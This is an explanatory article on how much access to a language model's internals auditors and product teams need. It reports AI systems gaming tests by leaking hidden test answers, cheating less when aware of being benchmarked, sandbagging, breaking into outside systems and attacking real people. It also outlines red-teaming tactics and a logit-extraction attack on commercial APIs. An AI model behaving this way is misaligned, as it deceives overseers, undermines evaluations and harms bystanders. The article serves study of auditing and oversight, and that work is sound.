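# How much access to a language model's internals is needed to understand it and build products safely

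## What is inside a language model, and what are the levels of access to it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on trillions of words and offer them through chat apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one piece of software send requests to another. Most people who use a model, and most outsiders who test one, only send text to a server and read what comes back. Some outsiders can also see the probabilities behind each word, or download the whole model. The staff who built it can also read the training data and the records of the training runs. "Model access" is the usual name for how much of all this a person can reach, and a common claim is that deeper access gives better understanding.

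### One prompt, step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Before the model runs, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long word may become several tokens, as when "computation" is split into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. If a prompt contains "capital" and "Dallas" and ends with "is", for example, they can carry information from the first two words to the last. Other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons,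 process each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the prompt.

The weights, also called parameters, are learned numbers that stay the same from prompt to prompt. A current model has billions of them, and each layer uses its weights to multiply and add the numbers it receives. Anyone with the weights file, the code that applies the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

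At the end of the stack the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For token *i* with logit *z*,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary held only "Austin", "Dallas" and "Houston", with logits of 5, 3 and 2. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At 0.5 "Austin" rises to 0.98, and as the temperature approaches zero the top token always wins. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, here about −0.17 for "Austin" at temperature 1. The software then draws one token according to these odds, adds it to the text and runs the whole network again for the next. Reasoning models produce their chain of thought,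 the text they write for themselves before the answer, in just this way.

Gradients come from training. The developer's software shows the network a text whose next token is already known and computes a loss, for instance −log *p*, which is large when the network gave the right token a low probability. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Those slopes are the gradient, and the software moves every weight a small step against its slope:

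$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with *L* the loss and *η* the step size. The same calculation is useful after training. A researcher can hold the weights fixed and compute which change to the *input* would most raise the probability of an answer that the model normally refuses to give. A chat window returns no gradients, so an attacker or auditor who has only the window must search for such inputs by trial and error.

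The answer "Austin" does not show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues approximated the model's activations with 30 million more readable units, called features, and found a group that was active for Texas. When they suppressed that group and switched on the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". They concluded that the model used the two-step route and a memorised shortcut alongside it. An outsider with an API key could have asked the model to explain its answer but could not have made the swap. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying results from the technique on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

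### The pipeline and the product

Most companies keep their training process private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is an exception, and describes each stage of training a family of models in detail. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and academic PDFs. Each model was then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to prepare it for long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

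Post-training turns the model into an assistant. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, it had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for outputs that score well, many of which are answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine of those days. The team saved checkpoints during training, which are copies of the model at particular points in the process.

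Those nine days matter more than their share suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Someone who knew everything about a model's pretraining data would still miss much of what shaped its behaviour.

Models described as "open" differ in how much of the pipeline their developers release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 or Google's Gemma 3, but usually not its training data. A fully open model, such as Olmo, the Swiss Apertus or Stanford's Marin, also comes with training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training alters models, compares six base models with their finished versions. It could trace the changes stage by stage only for the two Olmo models and Apertus,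 because only their developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. Some open-weight releases include even less. Alibaba published no base model for its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot compare that model before and after post-training.

A commercial product adds other parts to the finished model. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company or its customer places before the user's text. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. The product may also give the model tools to call and documents to search, and its servers log what happens. When a chatbot refuses a request, the cause may be the weights, the system prompt or a classifier, and the user usually cannot tell which. Some companies also keep a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse.

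### Four levels of access

Early debate about access was mostly about whether a laboratory should release its model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed treating a trained model as a tool as well as a file that people can copy, since a company can let people use the tool in limited ways while keeping the file. Withholding part of the information works badly by comparison. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Shevlane mainly wanted to prevent misuse, but noted that lending the tool could also let academics run interpretability tests, which examine a model's inner workings, on a model that stays private.

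Bucknall and Trager asked what access different kinds of safety research need. They sorted access into sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and a "meta" category that includes training data and checkpoints. They also coded 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of 25 interpretability papers, 14 used a model built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used openly released models, and none relied on an API alone. Of 15 papers that evaluated what models do, five used only an API. They concluded that the access required varies greatly by research area. However, the counts partly reflect the access people could get in early 2023. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied in-house models, compared with one of the 18 from academics. The interviews help correct for this because researchers described projects they had dropped for lack of access.

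Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies give trusted outside researchers more than sampling, including logits and fine-tuning. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that rigorous audits require access to the model's internals and to the developer's data and documents. They took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box". At the time, outside auditors of leading models mainly sent prompts and read the replies. Casper and colleagues objected that queries can reveal failures, but no finite number can show that there are none, and that queries do not let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it. With the internals, auditors can use gradients to search for failures, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. With the documents,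 they can see where the developer tested too little. Casper and colleagues quoted Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing, and called the claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because queries are easy to repeat, work on any architecture, and test the system as it behaves in use. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access, and neither do Casper and colleagues. They surveyed techniques rather than running a trial with two groups of auditors, so their work shows that deeper access makes more methods possible but provides much weaker evidence about how many more problems an auditor would find.

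The table follows their four levels, except that a fine-tuning service counts as grey-box.

| Level | What it includes | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs, nothing more | Chat users, most API customers, most outside evaluators |
| Grey-box | Partial access beyond outputs: token probabilities, some activations or a fine-tuning service | API customers where the company sells these features, some outside evaluators |
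| White-box | Full use of weights, activations and gradients | Academics working on open-weight models, the developer's research staff |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results, staff | The developer's employees; outside evaluators in small part; anyone, for the published data and code of a fully open model |

The first three levels are cumulative, but outside-the-box access is independent of them. An academic who downloads Gemma 3 can compute any gradient but cannot look up what data Google trained it on. An employee on a policy team may read every internal test report without ever opening the weights.

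### Where the boundaries blur

Writers disagree about what these labels cover, most clearly in the case of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list it as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classes training on one's own data as grey-box and training with one's own loss function as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), published the same month, classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, along with source code and company documents. Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers, though the last has dozens of authors and states that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

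The two schemes also classify other items differently. Charnock and colleagues treat the raw chain of thought as black-box because the model outputs it as text, while Brundage and colleagues treat it as grey-box because companies usually hide it. Helpful-only models are black-box in the first scheme and outside-the-box in the second. Brundage and colleagues also classify training data inconsistently, listing it as outside-the-box in their table of access levels and as part of white-box access in their glossary.

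A third meaning comes from Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), who study how to investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. In their running example, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the system prompt, the server logs, the document store and the record of every tool call, but not the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the firm has black-box access to the model and some outside-the-box access to the deployment.

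An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" may have seen token probabilities, trained the model on new data or read server logs. These support different conclusions, so a reader of the evaluation needs to know which it was. Part of the problem is that the term places access on a single scale from black-box to white-box. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) prefer to ask which part of the model is available, what can be done with it, and who may do it. They warn that the phrase "spectrum of access" suggests that more access is steadily more useful in every field. The operations are also hard to rank neatly. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can switch off part of a network and see the effect on its output without seeing the numbers in that part.

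### Using the weights without holding them

"White-box" access covers two situations that differ a good deal in practice. An auditor may download the weights and run them on their own machines, or may work through a terminal or special interface while the developer's servers carry out the computation and return the result. Casper and colleagues call the second "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any white-box procedure but cannot copy the parameters, which is the only difference from full white-box access in their list of auditing techniques. The two are in principle equally useful for finding out how a model works.

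Having a copy of a model and using it on the developer's servers differ in who controls the model. Someone with a copy can keep the same version for years, share it, or train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't monitor this or take the copy back. On its own servers, the developer can log every request, refuse some, and end access. This protects the model but makes auditors dependent on the company they are auditing. One proposed compromise gives auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data so they can write and debug their tests, which the developer then runs on the real model and data.

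Existing services let customers run only a few procedures on a model's weights without seeing them. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-3.5 let customers change the model's weights but not view them. An interface for arbitrary procedures would have to be comprehensive, flexible and secure, and in 2024 Casper and colleagues still described designing one as an open research problem.

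## How much can be learned from inputs and outputs alone?

A language model affects people through its outputs, such as advice, code and commands to other software, so someone with only black-box access can still study the behavior that causes harm. If a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee, the customer loses the same amount of money whatever computation inside the model produced the error, and a tester can find the error by asking about the fee.

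The tester is also studying the whole product. A researcher who looks only at the weights will miss a fault in the system prompt or a safety classifier. The tester also doesn't need a theory of how the network computes its answers. This helps because methods such as the one that traced the "Austin" answer often give no satisfying result.

The main difficulty with black-box testing used to be the human labour it required, but AI agents now do much of that work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which is more than any human team could have read.

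Testing the whole product is a limited way to learn about the model itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can reach only the public version may measure its guardrails instead of the model's abilities, and that request limits may leave them with too few samples. A refusal is good evidence of what today's users will get, but weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past the filter.

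### The main methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A program or a second model marks the answers, and the score is usually the share that pass. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare two models or repeat the test later. But a model can pass without doing the task. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code detailing the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

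Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model fail. A red-teamer might start with a plain request for something harmful, then reword it, wrap it in a story, spread it over several turns or hide an instruction in a document that the model will read. The red-teamer keeps whatever works and varies it further. Results can differ a good deal by subject, and an average over all subjects can hide those differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in multi-turn tests the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

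Testers can also change one feature of an input and hold the rest fixed. To find out whether a model treats loan applicants differently by name, a tester writes one application, makes a copy with a different name, and submits both. Each version must be submitted many times, because the software draws tokens at random and may approve an application once and reject it the next time. In an invented example, the model approves the first version 120 times out of 200 and the second 90 times out of 200. The gap of 15 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten tries each, six approvals against four would be very weak evidence. The larger experiment shows, without access to the model's internals, that the name causes a difference in the decision, at least for this application.

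*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends this idea to every token in a prompt. In one example, the model's answer to a request for legal advice depends on the person's name, although the name is irrelevant to the question. The method samples many answers to the original prompt, then replaces one token with another of similar meaning and samples many answers to the altered prompt. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, so that "we suggest radiation therapy" and "radiation therapy is suggested" don't count as different advice.

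The last step compares the two sets of answers using a quantity called the energy distance. If *y* stands for answers to the original prompt, *y′* for answers to the altered one, and *d* for the distance between two answers, it is

$$E = 2\,\overline{d(y,y')} - \overline{d(y_i,y_j)} - \overline{d(y'_i,y'_j)}$$

where a bar means an average over pairs. If the replaced token made no difference, answers from the two sets are about as far apart as answers within one set, and *E* is close to zero. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value as large as the one observed. The procedure repeats this for several neighbours of each token, averages the results, and shades the prompt by importance.

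The method takes many queries. A 50-token prompt, with three neighbours per token and 20 samples per version, needs 3,020 queries. If the tester calls a token important whenever its p-value is below 0.05, two or three of the 50 will pass by chance even if none matters. Changing tokens one at a time can also miss a real dependence. For example, if a prompt mentions an applicant's nationality twice, altering either mention may change nothing because the other remains. Rauba and colleagues offer the method as a tool for exploration and support it mainly with illustrative examples, so there is little evidence yet on how often it picks out the right tokens.

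Even a reliable importance score would not show how the model reached its answer. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the earlier prompt changes the answer whether the model works out the state first or has memorised a capital for each city. A tester could invent a city and a state, describe them in the prompt and ask for the capital. A correct answer would show that the model can work out the state first, but not whether it did so for Dallas.

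In automated multi-turn auditing, an "investigator" model receives a scenario, plays the user, and adapts to what the target model does over many turns. It may also invent the results of tool calls. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Anthropic concluded from an automated assessment that Claude Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

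A model may be lenient when judging itself. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's procedure, the company used to avoid this by using a variant of its previous frontier model as investigator and judge. For Claude Mythos Preview, it tried both the older Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself in these roles, and the two sets of scores showed the same trends. This is evidence that Mythos Preview did not favour itself, though two models from the same company could still overlook the same things.

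### A blinded test of an AI auditor

Testers rarely know how much they have missed, because nobody has a full list of a real model's flaws. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. They audited 32 models, all much simpler than language models, that were trained on data from a stroke trial to predict a patient's risk of death or dependency from 25 facts such as age and blood pressure. They planted no flaw in eight of the models and one in each of the other 24: a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a known risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off.

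The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could give a model data on made-up patients, read the predicted log-odds (a rescaled probability) and run calculations on them, but it could not see the model's internals. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run and had the auditor examine each model three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, usually in about 15 minutes. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

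Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights for two of the clean neural networks, but this barely helped. With the weights, the auditor's simplified description of the networks reproduced their predictions with an R² of 0.951, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. Six runs on two small networks are weak evidence, but Liu and Yang had found the same in an earlier study of simulated networks. They attribute the auditor's success to its ability to compute.

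The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described something that was in the model but fell below the threshold, typically a small step in a model built out of steps, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not found in the model at all. The auditor listed more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). When it found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. That order helps a reader who already knows there is a flaw, but it is of little help with a clean model, because most of those runs also produced a list. The false alarms are easy to filter out, though, because a program can check each report with further queries.

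The 96% success rate may not carry over to language models. The prompt named the three kinds of problem, so the study does not show what the auditor would find without being told what to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote with those three kinds in mind found all 24 flaws. The inputs and outputs also differ. A stroke model takes 25 numbers and returns the same exact figure each time, while a language model accepts any text and returns a random sample. Getting exact log-odds from a chat model would count as grey-box access. Tests that plant flaws in language models, such as AuditBench, are better evidence of how well auditors would do on chatbots.

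### What a clean result allows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester runs *n* independent conversations without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

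After 3,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a product that handles a million conversations a day would produce 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean conversations. Nobody would run that many to rule out wrong opening hours, but 1,000 failures a day is far too many if each one gives someone help with a weapon.

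Serious failures can be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Anthropic found three of its break-ins by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 94% chance of containing none of the three. The scan also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. The 3/*n* formula holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If a judge model catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

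It also assumes that the samples are independent, and large test sets often aren't. In the stroke study the three runs on a model always agreed, so Liu and Yang treated their 72 runs as only 24 independent ones. They used a standard correction, in which *m* is the number of runs per group and *ρ* the correlation between runs in the same group:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A chatbot test might include 3,000 conversations, 100 from each of 30 scenarios. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between conversations from the same scenario reduces the effective number to about 275 and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Running the same scenarios repeatedly is the easiest way to make a test set look large, but it adds little information about scenarios the test leaves out.

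The hardest assumption to meet is that the test inputs resemble real ones. If a model fails only when a user writes in Tamil about medication, a test with no such conversations can't detect that failure, whether it has 3,000 conversations or three million. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from security tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Red-teamers break the assumption on purpose by picking inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. Finding a failure this way proves that it exists but doesn't show how common it is in ordinary use, and the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply if they find none. Real inputs also change as people find new uses for a product, and the company may replace the model behind an API without telling anyone.

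### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a stroke model, which cannot tell an audit from a real patient, recent language models can often tell when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is a problem for black-box testing because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model puts into words, in its answer or its chain of thought, from awareness that appears only in its internals. A tester who reads only outputs can at best count the first kind.

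*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when someone is evaluating them. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a higher figure than most in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

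The figure shows that in this test the model almost always raised the possibility that it was being tested. It does not show that the model concluded it was, or that the thought made it behave any better or worse. It also does not measure how often the same model has the thought while doing real work, and a model that raised the possibility everywhere would score just as high. Only 4% of runs lacked the thought, which leaves very few to compare with the rest.

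Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something different and requires access to the model's internals. As cheema describes it, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The shares for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic still gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For another model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the behavioural effects had so far been modest.

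Experiments that change what a model knows about a test are more informative than counts of how often it suspects one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, then added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while for the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a few days and used a single test environment. But it suggests that a low cheating rate in an obvious trap may not carry over to ordinary work, and Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws.

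A larger comparison suggests the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured, though this is only a guess because the two studies used different tasks.

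Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, but testers still have reason to treat bad behaviour more seriously than good behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Because a model can be wrong about being in a test, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

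Good behaviour is harder to interpret. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew of the test. After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer ones behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They openly disagree about whether the newer models had better training or had recognised the test, and the good behaviour fits both explanations. Hsu and Arnesen could compare their tests with real use because OpenAI has records of that use, which an outsider with only an API key lacks.

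## What do token probabilities, raw reasoning and fine-tuning add?

An outsider who only reads a model's outputs must sample it many times to learn how likely it is to give a particular answer. Token probabilities help with this. The outsider also often can't tell whether a model that fails a task was unable to do it or held back, and the raw chain of thought and fine-tuning help with that. A developer can offer all three while keeping the weights on its own servers. But each is also useful to competitors or attackers, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Google had both cut back what ordinary customers could get.

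### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a harmful answer is five tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1, so the whole answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A tester who can only sample answers needs about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and one sighting would give only a rough idea of the rate. A tester who can get the model's probabilities for a chosen text can add the answer to the end of the prompt and run the network once. That gives all five probabilities, because the network makes a prediction at every position. From these, the tester can estimate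 that a product receiving this prompt a million times a day would give the answer about ten times a day.

Probabilities also make estimates of common answers more precise, which Charnock and colleagues count among the main benefits of this access for evaluators. The invented loan experiment in the previous section took 400 samples to show that a name changed the model's decision. If the model replied with the single word "approve" or "reject", two passes would give both approval rates without sampling error. The probabilities themselves may still be noisy. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that OpenAI's servers could return different probabilities for the same query, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

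A score applies to one exact wording. If a thousand different wordings carry the same harmful content, and each has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the model will produce that content 1 time in 100. A low score for one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model won't produce the content. Sampling avoids this problem if the judge recognises every wording.

Reasoning models add another difficulty, because the answer depends on the chain of thought *c* that the model writes first:

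$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the overall probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning the model could write, and there are far too many chains to list. One pass through the model gives the answer's probability after one particular chain. The tester still has to sample chains, but averaging the answer's probability over them gives a less noisy estimate than counting how often the answer appears.

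Few commercial services now make this easy. OpenAI once returned log-probabilities for the tokens in a prompt, which allowed scoring in one pass, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that it removed the option in 2023. If an API returns log-probabilities only for the tokens it generates, a tester can rebuild the score by sending the prompt, reading the probability of the first answer token, adding that token to the prompt and repeating for the next one. This works only when each answer token is on the short list of likely tokens that the API returns. A token with a probability of 0.1 is always among the top ten, but it may be missing from a list of five.

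### How probabilities reveal a model's size

Carlini and colleagues showed that these numbers can expose facts about a model that its developer keeps secret. In the last step before softmax, a language model multiplies its final activation *h*, a list of *d* numbers, by a matrix of weights *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*, the hidden dimension, so the logits *z* can't vary freely. The early LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

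In a toy model with three tokens, a hidden dimension of 1 and weights of 2, 1 and −1, an activation of 1 gives logits of 2, 1 and −1, and an activation of 3 gives logits of 6, 3 and −3. Every prompt gives a point on the same straight line, so an observer who plots a few points can see that the hidden dimension is 1 without seeing the weights or activations. If the hidden dimension were 2, the points would lie on a plane. For a real model, the observer collects logits from many random prompts and counts the independent directions they contain. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the true hidden dimension, and then stopped.

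Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of logits. At most they gave log-probabilities for the top few tokens, but they also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to block a word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice, *R*. If *y* stands for the log-probabilities that the API returned, then for each token *i*

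$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Repeating this with other tokens gave them the logits they needed, apart from a shift common to all of them.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models. For two small ones, ada and babbage, they found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 at a cost of $1 and $2. Recovering the whole matrix *W* for these models, up to a linear transformation, cost $4 and $12. Finding the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that these dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not extract the matrices of the two GPT-3.5 models, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

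Finlayson and colleagues independently had the same idea and measured the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo at between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought corrupted outputs had inflated the measurement and estimated the true size at about 4,096 because developers usually pick powers of two, so the estimate is partly a guess.

The hidden dimension is a clue to a model's total number of parameters, but the attack recovers only one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning that one. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities isn't enough if customers can still set a bias on tokens, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until it becomes the model's first choice, which reveals how far behind it was. The attack cost about a tenth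 as much when the API offered both log-probabilities and bias.

The same geometry could help auditors detect changes to a model. The set of logits a model can produce works as a signature of its last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues used it to distinguish one checkpoint of a small model from those just before and after it. If a company's model starts giving different logits within the same set, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the set itself changes, the company has probably retrained the model more fully. A customer could use this to detect a silent replacement, but not after the company stops providing the logits.

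Companies also worry about distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". A full set of probabilities shows how the teacher ranked every possible token, while sampled text shows only the token chosen at each step. Withholding probabilities slows copying but doesn't prevent it, because developers can train a student on text alone. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes how to save the best answers from GPT-4.1 and train the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on them.

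The newest closed models give customers little access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Support was less clear for earlier reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer quoted an error message that ruled out log-probabilities for reasoning models, but the same customer still got some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic lets customers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists log-probabilities and token biases among the ignored settings.

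In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". That was an overstatement, because log-probabilities show which other words the model was likely to write but not why. J_Kvt later asked on Google's forum why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this was intended. Neither that reply nor OpenAI's changelog gives a reason. Anyone running an open-weight model can still compute every probability, which may partly determine the choice of model for product teams that use these numbers as confidence scores.

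### Raw chain of thought

A model that gets a chemistry question wrong in a safety test may not know the chemistry, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The answer can look the same in both cases. But if the chain of thought contains the right answer followed by a plan to hide it, the evaluator has direct evidence of sandbagging.

For this reason, OpenAI let several outside organisations read GPT-5's reasoning when they tested the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this helped the testers identify sandbagging or scheming that might not have been visible otherwise. Charnock and colleagues point out that reading the reasoning can also help an evaluator tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

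Ordinary customers of closed models usually can't see the full reasoning. Anthropic's own API can return a summary of Claude's thinking, and OpenAI has also offered summaries. A summary is enough for a user who wants to know roughly how the model approached a problem. It is much weaker evidence for an auditor, because it may omit the one important sentence among thousands of words, and the auditor can't see what it left out. If an auditor used summaries to count how often a model mentions being tested, the count would depend partly on which remarks the summaries kept. People who run open-weight reasoning models themselves can read the full reasoning.

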